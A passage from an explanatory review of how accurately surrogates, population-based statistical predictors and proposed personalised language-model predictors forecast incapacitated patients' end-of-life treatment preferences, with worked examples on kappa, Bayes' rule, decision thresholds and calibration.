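When surrogates are wrong, they often lean towards what they would want for themselves, which psychologists call projection. In 2001, Fagerlin and colleagues asked surrogates for both their own preferences and their predictions, and found that the predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the patients'. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (2007) found the same pattern among married couples in a long-running Wisconsin study. Spouses mispredicted treatment preferences 13% of the time for a scenario involving cognitive impairment and 26% of the time for one involving physical pain. Both husbands and wives projected, whether or not they were the formally appointed surrogate and whether or not the couple had discussed the subject.

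Projection can be reasonable. If a daughter knows little about her mother's wishes, her own preference may be the best clue she has, because they share a family, many opinions, and perhaps a religion. Projection does harm when she has evidence that her mother's preferences differ from hers but relies on her own anyway. These cases are hard to separate in an experiment that only counts how often surrogates' predictions match patients' choices. If most people in a study would refuse a treatment, many surrogates who answer for themselves will be right.

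Some apparent errors of prediction may also reflect the surrogate's own preferences. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, surrogates believed that they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and part of the mismatch could come from different attitudes to risk. A husband may know that his wife would prefer a small chance of recovery to certain death, yet be unwilling to take that gamble with her life. His answer would then differ from hers even though he had predicted her choice correctly, because the researcher asked him to decide for her rather than to predict what she would choose.

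### Whether talking beforehand helps

Shalowitz and colleagues concluded that surrogates' predictions did not improve when they had talked with the patient in advance. The best evidence came from a randomised trial by Ditto and colleagues (2001), *Advance directives as acts of communication*. Surrogates who had discussed the patient's directive with the patient were right 71% of the time, compared with 74% for surrogates without that help. The difference is small and favours the surrogates without help, so there is no sign of a benefit that a slightly larger trial would have detected.

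Other studies have found that surrogates who had talked with the patient predicted more accurately. In one study of 300 pairs, led by Sulmasy and included in the review by Clayton and colleagues, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if patient and surrogate had spoken in detail about end-of-life care. But the study did not assign pairs to talk, and those who discuss death in detail may already understand each other better, or hold firmer views that are easier to predict. The trials are better evidence on whether starting a conversation changes anything, but reviewers disagree about what at least one of them found. Clayton and colleagues count a 1997 trial of 60 pairs, led by Matheis-Kraft, as showing that surrogates improved after hearing the patient discuss her values, while the 2006 review reported the opposite.

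Two newer trials tested longer and more structured conversations. Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, randomised 60 pairs of patients and surrogates in a Portuguese palliative care service, of whom 58 completed the trial. A doctor spent 40 to 50 minutes either going through the patient's advance directive with both of them or reviewing the patient's symptoms. A month later, the surrogates filled in the directive again on the patient's behalf. Agreement between surrogates and patients had risen on 8 of 12 items in the group that discussed the directive and on 3 of 12 in the other group. For refusing resuscitation, agreement rose from 72% to 83% with the discussion and fell from 66% to 62% without it. None of the changes was statistically significant, but with 29 pairs in each group, only a very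 large effect would have reached significance.

The dialysis trial by Song and colleagues was large enough to detect a moderate effect, and found one. Trained staff at some clinics met for about an hour with each patient and surrogate, asked how the two understood the illness, corrected misunderstandings and helped them set goals. Two weeks later, 61.0% of these pairs agreed in both imagined situations, compared with 50.3% of pairs at clinics that gave only the usual written information (odds ratio 1.61, 95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.31).

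This is the clearest reason to qualify the conclusion of 2006, but it calls for caution. Only 182 of the 231 pairs in the intervention group had usable answers at two weeks, compared with 187 of 195 in the control group, and the missing pairs may have agreed less. Because "not sure" counted as disagreement, the session could also raise agreement by helping patients make up their minds, without making surrogates any better at predicting their choices. Patients who had the session did report less difficulty weighing the options, which is a real and perhaps more important benefit, but a different one from improving surrogates' accuracy. Two weeks is also a short time, since a surrogate may need to remember the conversation years later.

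The control group improved as well, from 39.0 to 50.3%, although it had no session. Perhaps the questionnaire itself prompted some pairs to talk.

What patients and surrogates talk about may matter more than whether they talk. Volandes and colleagues showed some surrogates a video of a patient with advanced dementia and gave others a spoken description of the disease. All the surrogates who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. The study had only 14 pairs and three options to choose from, so the result is weak evidence by itself. But the idea is sensible. If a mother pictures forgetfulness when she hears "dementia" and her son pictures somebody who cannot swallow, they can know each other well and still give different answers.

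Ordinary conversations may mostly affect surrogates' confidence. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of what older adults know about their partners' wishes, reports earlier evidence that discussion makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know, without clearly making them more accurate. Song and colleagues designed one measure to separate surrogates who knew the patient's wishes from those who only felt sure of them, by combining surrogate-patient agreement with the surrogate's confidence.

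### Agreement by chance

An accuracy of 68% may not show that relatives know something about the patient, because people's preferences are lopsided. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment. A surrogate who knew nothing about any of them and guessed "refuse" at random 70% of the time would be right in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 for refusals plus 0.3 × 0.3 for acceptances). A surrogate who always said "refuse" would be right in 70% of cases, which is higher than the relatives' average of 68%.

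Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement is what surrogates would reach if they answered "refuse" and "accept" as often as they actually did, but without regard to the patient. If surrogates say "refuse" for 70 of the 100 patients and are right 68% of the time, kappa is (0.68 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.24, which is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

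| Method, for 100 patients | Right about the 70 who refuse | Right about the 30 who accept | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "refuse" at random 70% of the time | 49 | 9 | 58% | 0 |
| Always say "refuse" | 70 | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Surrogates at the average accuracy | 54 | 14 | 68% | 0.24 |

These figures are illustrative, since the real base rate varies by treatment and illness. But the published kappas are also low. In the 1991 study, patients and surrogates agreed in 59 to 88% of cases, depending on the scenario and on whether the surrogate was a relative or a doctor, and kappa was never above 0.3. Most patients in that study wanted to be resuscitated, so a surrogate who assumed that every patient did would have been right most of the time.

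Kappa can also mislead when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In the control group of the Portuguese trial, 97% of pairs (28 of 29) agreed on whether the patient should have effective pain relief, yet kappa was 0. Kappa comes out at 0 if everyone said yes except one person in the pair that disagreed. The surrogates were nearly always right, but the question could not test how well they knew the patient, because hardly anyone turns down pain relief.

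Kappa measures how well surrogates can tell one patient from another, while accuracy measures how many patients would get what they said they wanted, so kappa is not the truer score of the two. The rule "always refuse" is slightly more accurate than the relatives in the table. The population predictors discussed in the next section start from this finding that a rule based only on what most people want can match surrogates' accuracy.

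Neither number reflects which patients the errors affect. Under "always refuse", all 30 patients who wanted treatment would die without it. The surrogates would refuse treatment for 16 of those patients and accept it for 16 others who did not want it. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to let someone die against her wishes than to keep her alive against them. The courts in *Conroy* and *Cruzan* thought letting the person die was worse, and a doctor who agreed would prefer the surrogates despite their lower accuracy.

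The direction of errors can also differ between groups. A 2010 study led by Schmid found that, in pairs that had done little planning, Black surrogates tended to choose too little treatment and White surrogates too much. Averaging the two groups together would hide this difference.

### The patient's answer as a yardstick

All of these studies count a surrogate's prediction as correct if it matches the patient's own answer to an imagined scenario. There is no better measure, because patients who have lost capacity can't say what they would choose. As a result, no one has ever measured how accurate surrogates are when they actually decide for a patient.

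Interviewing patients who recover would not solve this, because of the selection problem that Wendler raised on GeriPal. If Ms. P's children decline dialysis and she dies, she can never say that she would have wanted the chance. If they accept it and she recovers well enough to talk, she can say whether she is glad, but if she survives with too little understanding to answer, she cannot be interviewed either. The interviews would therefore include most of the patients for whom treatment went well and almost none of those for whom refusing it was a mistake.

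The imagined scenarios also leave out much of what surrogates do. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares the studies to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples try to guess each other's answers, and argues that the fixation on matching has distracted researchers from how surrogates actually make decisions. In a hospital, Ms. P's children can talk to each other, question her doctors and watch how she responds over several days. This may make them more accurate than a man alone with a questionnaire, but they are also frightened and tired, which may make them less accurate, and the experiments cannot show which is the case.

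Patients' own preferences may also change over time. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed studies that had asked the same people more than once and found preferences fairly stable, with more than 70% unchanged in most of the studies. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, dispute this. They reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients, and in 10 of the studies at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. They think the earlier conclusion rested on studies that asked patients only twice, within a short time. In the better studies in their own review, the share of patients who changed rose by about 7 percentage points with each additional interview.

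The two reviews may conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once, which becomes more likely the more often she is asked. Suppose every patient has a settled view but gives the opposite answer at random 15% of the time. If asked twice, about 26% of patients would give different answers. If asked five times, about 56% would change their answer at least once, even though no one's settled view had changed.

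Some of the change in preferences is surely real. Murali and colleagues found that preferences tended to change along with health, mood and understanding of the prognosis, which would not happen if the changes were random errors. Sviri and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of outpatients with advanced lung, heart or kidney disease changed their minds about resuscitation or ventilation within a year. The preference most relevant to Ms. P, how much a patient values extending life, may also be among the least settled. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for about six months. At least 80% gave consistent ratings to the importance of comfort, independence and three other goals, but only 61% did so for extending life.

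Both kinds of change affect how much error can be blamed on surrogates. If patients depart from their settled views 15% of the time, a surrogate who knew those views perfectly would still score only 85% in the standard experiment, because some of the patients' answers would not reflect those views. Up to 15 points of surrogates' 32-percentage-point shortfall could then come from patients' inconsistency rather than surrogates' ignorance. The 15% is an assumption, but it fits the finding that roughly three-quarters of preferences are unchanged at a second interview. A relative who is right 68% of the time is therefore not much worse at predicting a patient's answer than the patient's own previous answer is.

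Real changes in preference are a harder problem, because a prediction that was right when tested can be wrong by the time someone has to use it. Ms. P's remark about never putting her family through a long decline may have stated her wishes exactly when she made it. Her daughter is unsure whether it still held once Ms. P's grief had passed, and a questionnaire from the time of the remark could not have shown whether it would.

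## Predicting preferences from population data

A population predictor starts with what most people want, then narrows the estimate to people who resemble the patient. If Ms. P's son and daughter cannot agree on what she would choose, her doctor could enter her age, background and condition into a computer and tell them, for example, that 30% of similar people would want dialysis in her position.

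### From a survey to a probability

The ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler published a formal proposal in 2014, which Funer and Hempeler summarise. The predictor would work in five steps:

1. Researchers survey a large number of people, describe various medical situations to them, and ask which treatments they would want.
2. They record characteristics that tend to go with treatment preferences, such as age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, place of residence, education, occupation and religion. They also ask about health, general values and relevant personal experiences.
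3. They fit a statistical model, which estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with each preference.
4. When a patient loses capacity and nobody knows her wishes, her doctor enters her characteristics and her medical situation.
5. The model returns the probability that she would want the treatment.

Logistic regression, a standard method for the third step, works with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose that 40% of non-religious women under 75 would want a ventilator after a severe stroke. Their odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. Suppose also that being over 75 multiplies the odds by 0.7, and being religious multiplies them by 1.8. For a religious woman over 75, the odds are then 0.67 × 0.7 × 1.8, or 0.84, which is a probability of about 46%. (These numbers are invented.)

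Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, who had reviewed surrogates' accuracy in 2006, proposed a "population-based treatment indicator" in 2007, seven years before the 2014 design. Their 2007 paper, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, gives the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If a database showed that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that condition, his doctors would have strong evidence that he would refuse them too.

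A survey is unlikely to include many Native American men of a particular age and level of education. A model can still estimate their preferences by using everyone in the survey to estimate the separate effects of education, age and ethnicity, then multiplying those effects together. This assumes that education makes the same difference among Native American men as among everyone else. More flexible machine-learning methods can drop this assumption, but only if the data include enough people to reveal a difference.

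Researchers could also use hospital records in place of surveys. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) describes an imagined application called CareDecider, which engineers might train on the care decisions of past patients. It would also ask each user extra questions, perhaps choosing the most informative ones. Records are attractive because patients made these decisions about illnesses they actually had. However, the sickest patients often lack capacity, so surrogates will have made many of the recorded decisions about them, and a model trained on those decisions would reproduce the surrogates' mistakes.

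### The 1% rule

Researchers had already tested the simplest kind of prediction, which uses no personal characteristics. In 2000, Smucker and colleagues reported that modal preferences (the most common answer to each question) predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as accurately as the patients' chosen surrogates did. In 2002, Houts and colleagues published a study, subtitled *The Majority Rules*, on predicting such choices over time.

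Shalowitz and colleagues built their first indicator from opinion polls and other published data on what Americans want. Most Americans regarded a permanent coma, or a permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate, as no better than death. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Many also said they would want life-saving treatment if it offered even a 1% chance of a condition they found acceptable. The rule the researchers derived from these findings was to predict that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise.

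The researchers tested the indicator on scenarios from the studies of surrogates. They used only those that involved a life-saving treatment, described the likely outcome in terms the polls covered, and reported both what patients wanted and how often surrogates were right. For each scenario, the indicator's accuracy was the share of patients who wanted what it predicted. Overall, the indicator was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates in 78.4%.

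Both figures are about ten percentage points above surrogates' usual accuracy of 68%. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the scenarios they kept were easier than those they left out, since many concerned the patient's current health or familiar subjects such as coma and resuscitation. The result is therefore weak evidence about hard cases, where people's preferences divide more evenly and a rule that follows the majority must be wrong more often.

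The test also did not quite apply the 1% rule. Many of the scenarios gave no percentages, so the researchers had the indicator predict refusal when the text described the patient's prospects negatively and acceptance when it described them positively. One scenario described recovery from a coma as "unlikely", so the tested version predicted that the patient would refuse treatment. But an unlikely recovery may still have a 5% chance, in which case the 1% rule would predict that she wants treatment. The difference matters for Ms. P, who, we assumed earlier, has a one in five chance of going home. The 1% rule predicts that she would want treatment, but the tested version would predict that she would refuse it if her doctor had written that she was unlikely to go home.

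The comparison supports only the claim that, in fairly easy cases, a stranger who knows whether the outlook is good or bad can predict a patient's preference as accurately as a relative can. Relatives may still know something useful, because they and the indicator may have been right about different patients. The indicator makes the same prediction for everyone in the same condition, so it is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority, and a relative may recognise some of those patients.

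Shalowitz and colleagues argued that adding personal characteristics would probably make the indicator more accurate than surrogates. They had no data, for example, on which Americans would want to be kept alive in a coma, or on how much people's answers depend on the treatment, although patients are more likely to decline invasive procedures than pills.

### The first trained model

No one tested this with machine learning for 18 years. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, a long-running study of older people, to try to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data. Another used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and a third added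 richer information about the person's own preferences.

The researchers measured accuracy by fivefold cross-validation. They divided the participants into five groups, trained a model on four of them, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used once for testing. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the people it was trained on. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' answers more accurately than their partners did. Even the demographic model did so, using only information that a hospital could collect on an admission form.

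However, outperforming partners is a low standard if partners are no more accurate than a rule that predicts the same answer for everyone. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,469 people aged 58 and over from the Swiss part of the same survey and estimated that 65.2% of that age group wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, predicting "resuscitate" for everyone would have been right about 65% of the time. The best model would have gained only about 5 percentage points over that rule, correcting roughly one in six of its mistakes. The two samples are not identical, so the true gain could be somewhat larger or smaller.

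A gain of this size would still matter if hospitals used the model for thousands of patients. But the gain is much smaller than the gap between 70.6% and the 50% expected from a coin toss, which suggests that most of the model's accuracy comes from the base rate. Age, education and medical history seem to predict only weakly which older people would refuse resuscitation. Some of the remaining error may also arise because people's answers change between interviews.

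The study covers one yes-or-no question, while Ms. P's children must decide about dialysis now and perhaps about a tracheostomy next week. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) say this kind of mismatch is why no hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the original proposal. In their view, designers have treated predictors as elaborate copies of advance directives, which state a few general preferences and ignore the setting, the time available and the people involved. They recommend designing predictors for a particular setting, such as intensive care for severe brain injury.

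The criticism is fair, but another, simpler explanation is that for most of those 18 years hospitals had little to adopt except a rule of thumb and a proposal for a large survey. Starke and colleagues describe their model as the first proof of concept for a predictor trained with machine learning.

### What a model learns from misinformed answers

Participants in the Swiss survey greatly overestimated survival after resuscitation. Meier and colleagues examined answers to a question about how likely a 70-year-old in Switzerland is to survive until leaving hospital after being resuscitated outside one. The true figure is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, from four options. Random guessing would have produced about 25% correct answers, so most people believed that resuscitation works much better than it does, rather than simply not knowing the figure.

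People who chose the right range were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for age, education, health and other characteristics. If the belief itself causes this difference, correcting the beliefs of the other 90.7% would lower the share who want resuscitation by about 16 points, from 65% to 49%, and a predictor would no longer have that majority to rely on.

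The survey alone cannot show that the belief causes the preference, because people who already dislike the idea of resuscitation may have read more about it. But Meier and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which researchers told patients the survival rate before asking what they wanted, and most declined. Swissinfo's *Swiss overestimate survival chances after resuscitation* reports a similar link in another Swiss survey, where 80% of respondents wanted resuscitation and their estimate of the chance of survival was the most important predictor of their answer.

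Health professionals have seen more resuscitations than most people and are less likely to want one themselves. *Misconceptions and do not resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations* surveyed 1,803 health professionals in Switzerland. Of these, 53.2% would choose not to be resuscitated themselves, and 85% chose this when they took the perspective of a 70-year-old patient whose heart had stopped outside hospital. Their preferences are an imperfect guide to what informed patients would want, because their work may have left them with vivid memories of the worst outcomes.

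A model trained on survey answers from people who believe that resuscitation usually works predicts what a person would choose under that same mistaken belief. Substituted judgment aims instead at the choice the person would make if well informed. Cross-validation cannot detect the problem, because the test answers contain the same mistake as the training answers. It can even penalise the better prediction. A husband who knows the survival rate might correctly judge that his wife would refuse resuscitation if she knew it too, but his prediction would count as wrong if she had ticked "resuscitate" on her form.

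The wording of the question may have added to the distortion. It offered resuscitation or no resuscitation, without mentioning comfort care, and Meier and colleagues suspect that some people took "no resuscitation" to mean being abandoned.

Researchers could correct this by telling people the survival rate and describing the alternatives before asking what they want, but that would require new surveys. A cheaper method would be to record what each respondent believes about survival and have the model predict how someone with the same characteristics but a correct belief would answer. This assumes that everyone else, if they learned the survival rate, would answer like the few people who already knew it, which is doubtful if those few were interested in the subject because of an unusual attitude to death.

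### Combining a prediction with a relative's answer

Ms. P's doctor can draw on both the model and her children by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

Take 100 patients like Ms. P, of whom 30 would want dialysis and 70 would refuse it. Suppose each has a surrogate who is right 68% of the time, whichever the patient wants. The surrogates will say "yes" for about 20 of the 30 who want dialysis and, by mistake, for about 22 of the 70 who do not. Of the 43 or so patients whose surrogates say "yes", just under half really want dialysis. The surrogate's answer has raised the probability from 30% to about 48%. In terms of odds, the calculation is:

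odds after a "yes" = odds before × (chance of a "yes" if the patient wants treatment ÷ chance of a "yes" if she does not)

= (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.68 ÷ 0.32) = 0.91, or a probability of 48%

If the surrogate says "no", the probability falls to about 17%. If Ms. P's daughter says "yes" and her son says "no", and they are equally reliable and judge independently, their answers cancel out and the doctor's estimate remains 30%.

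Even when a surrogate says "yes", the patient is slightly more likely to refuse dialysis than to want it. Predicting refusal for all 100 patients, whatever their surrogates say, would therefore be correct most often. The surrogates' answers are still informative because they separate patients with a 48% chance of wanting dialysis from patients with a 17% chance, and a doctor may have good reason to treat those two groups differently.

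The calculation depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the relative's errors are unrelated to the characteristics in the model. Suppose Ms. P's daughter says "yes" because she and her mother belong to a church that encourages people to accept treatment. If the model already accounts for Ms. P's religion, combining its prediction with the daughter's answer counts the church's influence twice. Such overlap is likely because relatives tend to project their own preferences onto the patient.

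The other assumption is that surrogates are equally accurate about patients who want treatment and patients who do not. In the previous section's illustration of chance agreement, surrogates were also right 68% of the time, but they were right about 54 of the 70 patients who would refuse treatment and only 14 of the 30 who would accept it. With those figures, a "yes" from the surrogate raises the probability that the patient wants treatment to 47%, almost the same as before, but a "no" lowers it to 23% instead of 17%.

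### How probable is probable enough

The doctor's decision depends both on the probability that the patient would want a treatment and on how bad it would be to wrongly give or withhold it. If Ms. P has a 30% chance of wanting dialysis, she would probably choose to forgo it, but withholding it carries a 30% risk of letting her die against her wishes.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient wants treatment, and suppose that wrongly withholding it is four times as bad as wrongly giving it. The expected harm is then 4*p* for withholding and 1 − *p* for treating, so treating does less expected harm when *p* is above 20%. If wrongly withholding is *k* times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + *k*), which is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad and 10% when wrongly withholding is nine times as bad.

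This 20% is easy to confuse with the 1% in the 2007 indicator, which is a chance of recovery used to predict what the patient wants. The 20% is a probability that she wants treatment, used to decide what to do when nobody is sure.

The threshold can reverse the ranking of methods by accuracy. The table uses the same 100 patients, 30 of whom want treatment, and counts each wrongly treated patient as 1 unit of harm and each wrongly untreated patient as 4.

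| Policy | Wrongly treated | Wrongly untreated | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 30 | 70% | 120 |
| Treat everybody | 70 | 0 | 30% | 70 |
| Follow surrogates who are equally accurate about both groups | 22.4 | 9.6 | 68% | 61 |
| Follow surrogates who are better at recognising refusals | 16 | 16 | 68% | 80 |

The most accurate policy does the most harm, and the least accurate does better than one of the two kinds of surrogate. This is because the surrogates in the last row miss more than half of the patients who want treatment. Even after one of them says "no", the probability that the patient wants treatment is 23%, which is still above the threshold. Two groups of surrogates with identical accuracy can therefore call for opposite decisions, so the many studies that report only overall accuracy leave out information a doctor would need.

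Treating everybody also means imposing treatment on 70 people who would refuse it, which few doctors would accept. Objecting to that result implies that a ratio of four is too high, but surveys of treatment preferences don't establish the right ratio. One reason to choose a high ratio is that death cannot be undone, whereas doctors can stop dialysis next week if Ms. P's wishes become clearer. But months of unwanted intensive care cannot be undone either, and some patients fear that more than death. Researchers could ask people which mistake they would rather others make about them, and a model could then predict a patient's threshold as well as their treatment choice.

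### Calibration and groups with different values

These calculations work only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of wanting treatment should want it. Accuracy does not measure calibration. Two models could make the same yes-or-no predictions, and so be equally accurate, even if one gives the patients likely to want treatment a probability of 70% and the other gives them 95%. If 70% is correct and a patient's daughter says "no", the probability should fall to about 52%, and the doctor should be very unsure. With the overconfident model, it would fall only to 90%, and the daughter's answer would hardly seem to matter.

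Calibration is also not enough by itself. A model that gave every patient the base rate would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctor would learn nothing specific to Ms. P from it. A model calibrated in one place also may not be calibrated in another. In the two Swiss surveys, 65% and 80% of respondents wanted resuscitation, so a model fitted to the first would give probabilities much too low for the people in the second.

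Good overall calibration can hide large errors about a minority. Suppose that 30% of a majority group of 900 people want a treatment, along with 60% of a minority group of 100. A model that does not distinguish between the groups gives everyone a probability of 33%, which matches the overall rate. If doctors treat only when the probability is above 50%, they will treat no one, following the wishes of 70% of the majority but only 40% of the minority.

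A test may not reveal the problem for a small group. A group that makes up half a percent of the population would have about nine members in a sample of 1,811, and a model could be wrong about all of them and lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood are a familiar example of a group with unusual values, but many of them tell their families or carry a card, and a predictor is meant for patients whose wishes nobody knows. The risk is greater for someone with unusual values and no relatives to report them. Doctors would have the most reason to rely on a predictor for such a patient, and nobody could tell them if it was wrong.

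*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports similar worries among people who have served as surrogates. Of the 26 interviewed, 21 supported the idea of using predictors. Interviewees' concerns included bias against minority groups and the use of predictions to deny patients expensive care. The interviews cannot show whether a working predictor would be less accurate for minorities. Surrogates can be biased too, since the 2010 study led by Schmid found that Black and White surrogates tended to err in opposite directions.

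The obvious remedy is to survey more people from minority groups and include ethnicity and religion in the model. Shalowitz and colleagues would include every characteristic linked to treatment preferences in the data, and no others. In the example above, the model could then correctly estimate 30% for one group and 60% for the other. But two patients with the same illness and prognosis could also receive different treatment because of their ethnicity. This raises an objection to using statistical evidence about individuals, which better data cannot resolve.

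Misinformation makes this remedy less reliable. If one group has had less access to good medical advice than another and overestimates what resuscitation can do, more of its members will say they want it. The model would treat this as a difference in the groups' values, even though it partly results from what doctors have told them.

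## Predicting preferences with language models built on one person

A population predictor gives two women with the same age, religion, education and illness the same probability of wanting dialysis, even if one has always said she would refuse it. A personal predictor would use what each woman has said, written and chosen. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed building one from a large language model, the kind of AI system used in chatbots, and called it the P4. Their group included Rid and Wendler, who had designed the population predictor.

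Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population predictor might indicate that most young women of her background would not want it, while a model built on S's own writing might still indicate a high chance that she would.

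### From a person's records to a prediction

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If Ms. P's doctor asked an ordinary model what she would want, its answer would reflect patterns in what other people have written. A P4 would work roughly like this:

1. With Ms. P's earlier permission, or her surrogate's, someone gathers text by or about her, such as emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires.
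2. Engineers adapt a general language model to this text.
3. Her doctor describes her condition, the treatment and the likely outcomes, and asks what she would choose.
4. The model returns the most likely choice, with an estimate of how strong and how certain her preference is. It might also predict how she would want the decision made, for instance how much say her children should have.
5. The model generates reasons for its prediction, which her children and doctors can compare with what they know of her.

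Earp and colleagues favour fine-tuning for the second step. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on Ms. P's text, which changes the numbers inside the model so that it is more likely to produce the kinds of things she wrote. Engineers can give some sources more weight by repeating them, for example by training the model on her medical questionnaire ten times and on her shopping history once. The alternative is prompting, which leaves the model unchanged and places her text before the doctor's question.

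With prompting, her children can check the same pages that the model received. Fine-tuning spreads her text through the model's parameters, and Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that no current method can reliably trace an answer back to a particular email. But decades of correspondence may exceed the maximum length of a prompt, in which case a program would first have to search the correspondence for passages that bear on the question.

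By 2024, only the idea's proposers had tested it on medical choices, in a few informal experiments. They based their case on results from related tasks. A model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett had answered new questions in a way that convincingly resembled his own answers. Other models had predicted individuals' film ratings, or their answers to one survey from their answers to another. Earp and colleagues admit that it is a large step from predicting film ratings to predicting life-and-death choices. Dennett is also an unusually easy subject, because he spent his career publishing his opinions.

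### Records left behind and answers given on purpose

Most people leave behind a lot of text, but little of it concerns medical treatment. The sources Earp and colleagues list include emails, blog posts, Facebook likes, purchases and browsing histories. Suppose Ms. P wrote a thousand emails about her grandchildren. The emails would show that she loved them, but not whether she would accept months on a ventilator for a chance of seeing them again or refuse it to spare them the sight of her there.

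Critics also doubt that such records are sincere. People post what they want others to see, and may hide opinions they expect to be judged for. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues cite evidence that some people express themselves more freely online than face to face, and that these people tend to post more often and more personally. A model might therefore be able to estimate whose posts are revealing. They add that people also try to present themselves well in formal planning conversations, for example by stressing family and religion over personal freedom. This is a fair point about sincerity, but planning conversations at least deal directly with the person's wishes about medical care.

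The alternative is to ask people about their preferences while they have capacity. Interviews and questionnaires can cover treatments directly. In a discrete choice experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two options that differ in several ways. Her choices can reveal how much she values things she might find hard to put into words.

Suppose Ms. P, while still well, had to choose between six months of life at home and a year in a nursing home, and chose home. When the nursing home option was raised to two years, she switched. Being at home is then worth more than six extra months of life to her, but less than 18. Asking her again with 18 months in the nursing home would narrow the range. Enough answers of this kind, including ones about pain, dependence and the burden on her family, would allow a model to predict her choice in a situation she had never considered.

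The drawback is that somebody has to sit down with the patient in advance. Most people never write an advance directive, and a person willing to work through dozens of dilemmas could have written one. Earp and colleagues concede that their questionnaires would face the same obstacles as directives. Few patients will therefore have the most informative data, and what is available for nearly everyone will contain little about treatment.

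Two other versions of the P4 would partly fill this gap. One would use answers that relatives give after the patient has lost capacity, and the algorithm would weight them. A model trained on the conflicting accounts of Ms. P's son and daughter would reproduce their mistakes, including any tendency to attribute their own wishes to her. The other version would start from a model trained on population surveys. Where Ms. P's own data was insufficient, it would base its predictions on the stated treatment preferences of people like her, which is better than basing them on internet text about dialysis.

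### What 85% accuracy meant

The best-known evidence that language models can imitate individuals comes from 2024, when Park and colleagues used interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The headline result was about 85%. Earp and colleagues cite this as the simulations' accuracy, and Marchegiani, who gives 84%, likewise treats it as the share of preferences that the simulations inferred correctly. It is actually a ratio:

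score = how often the simulation matched the person ÷ how often the person matched their own answers two weeks later

If, for example, people repeat 80% of their answers after two weeks, a score of 85% means that the simulation matched 68% of their answers (0.85 × 80%). Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, because no model can be expected to predict answers that people change at random. But the resulting score is not comparable to the 68% accuracy of relatives, which nobody has adjusted in this way. Dividing the relatives' score by the same 80% would also give 85%.

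The simulations also used prompting, giving the model the interview transcript as part of its input. Marchegiani thinks a fine-tuned model would almost certainly do worse, since even a model given the whole interview made many mistakes. That is a plausible guess, but an experiment would be needed to compare the two methods.

### Tests on medical choices

Later tests have come closer to the P4's purpose. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir gave the language model GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between two cancer treatments and asked it to predict others. The treatments differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, limits on health, and cost. The researchers used 50 synthetic patients, with 48 questions each, and generated their answers from data on real patients.

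Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports an average accuracy of 70.5% for GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 68.3 to 72.7%), about the level usually found for relatives. In another experiment, accuracy was 53% when the model received 5 sample questions, barely better than chance for a choice between two options. It rose to 64% with 10 questions, then levelled off. The model was more accurate when the options differed more noticeably, so it may be least accurate for finely balanced decisions, where families most need help.

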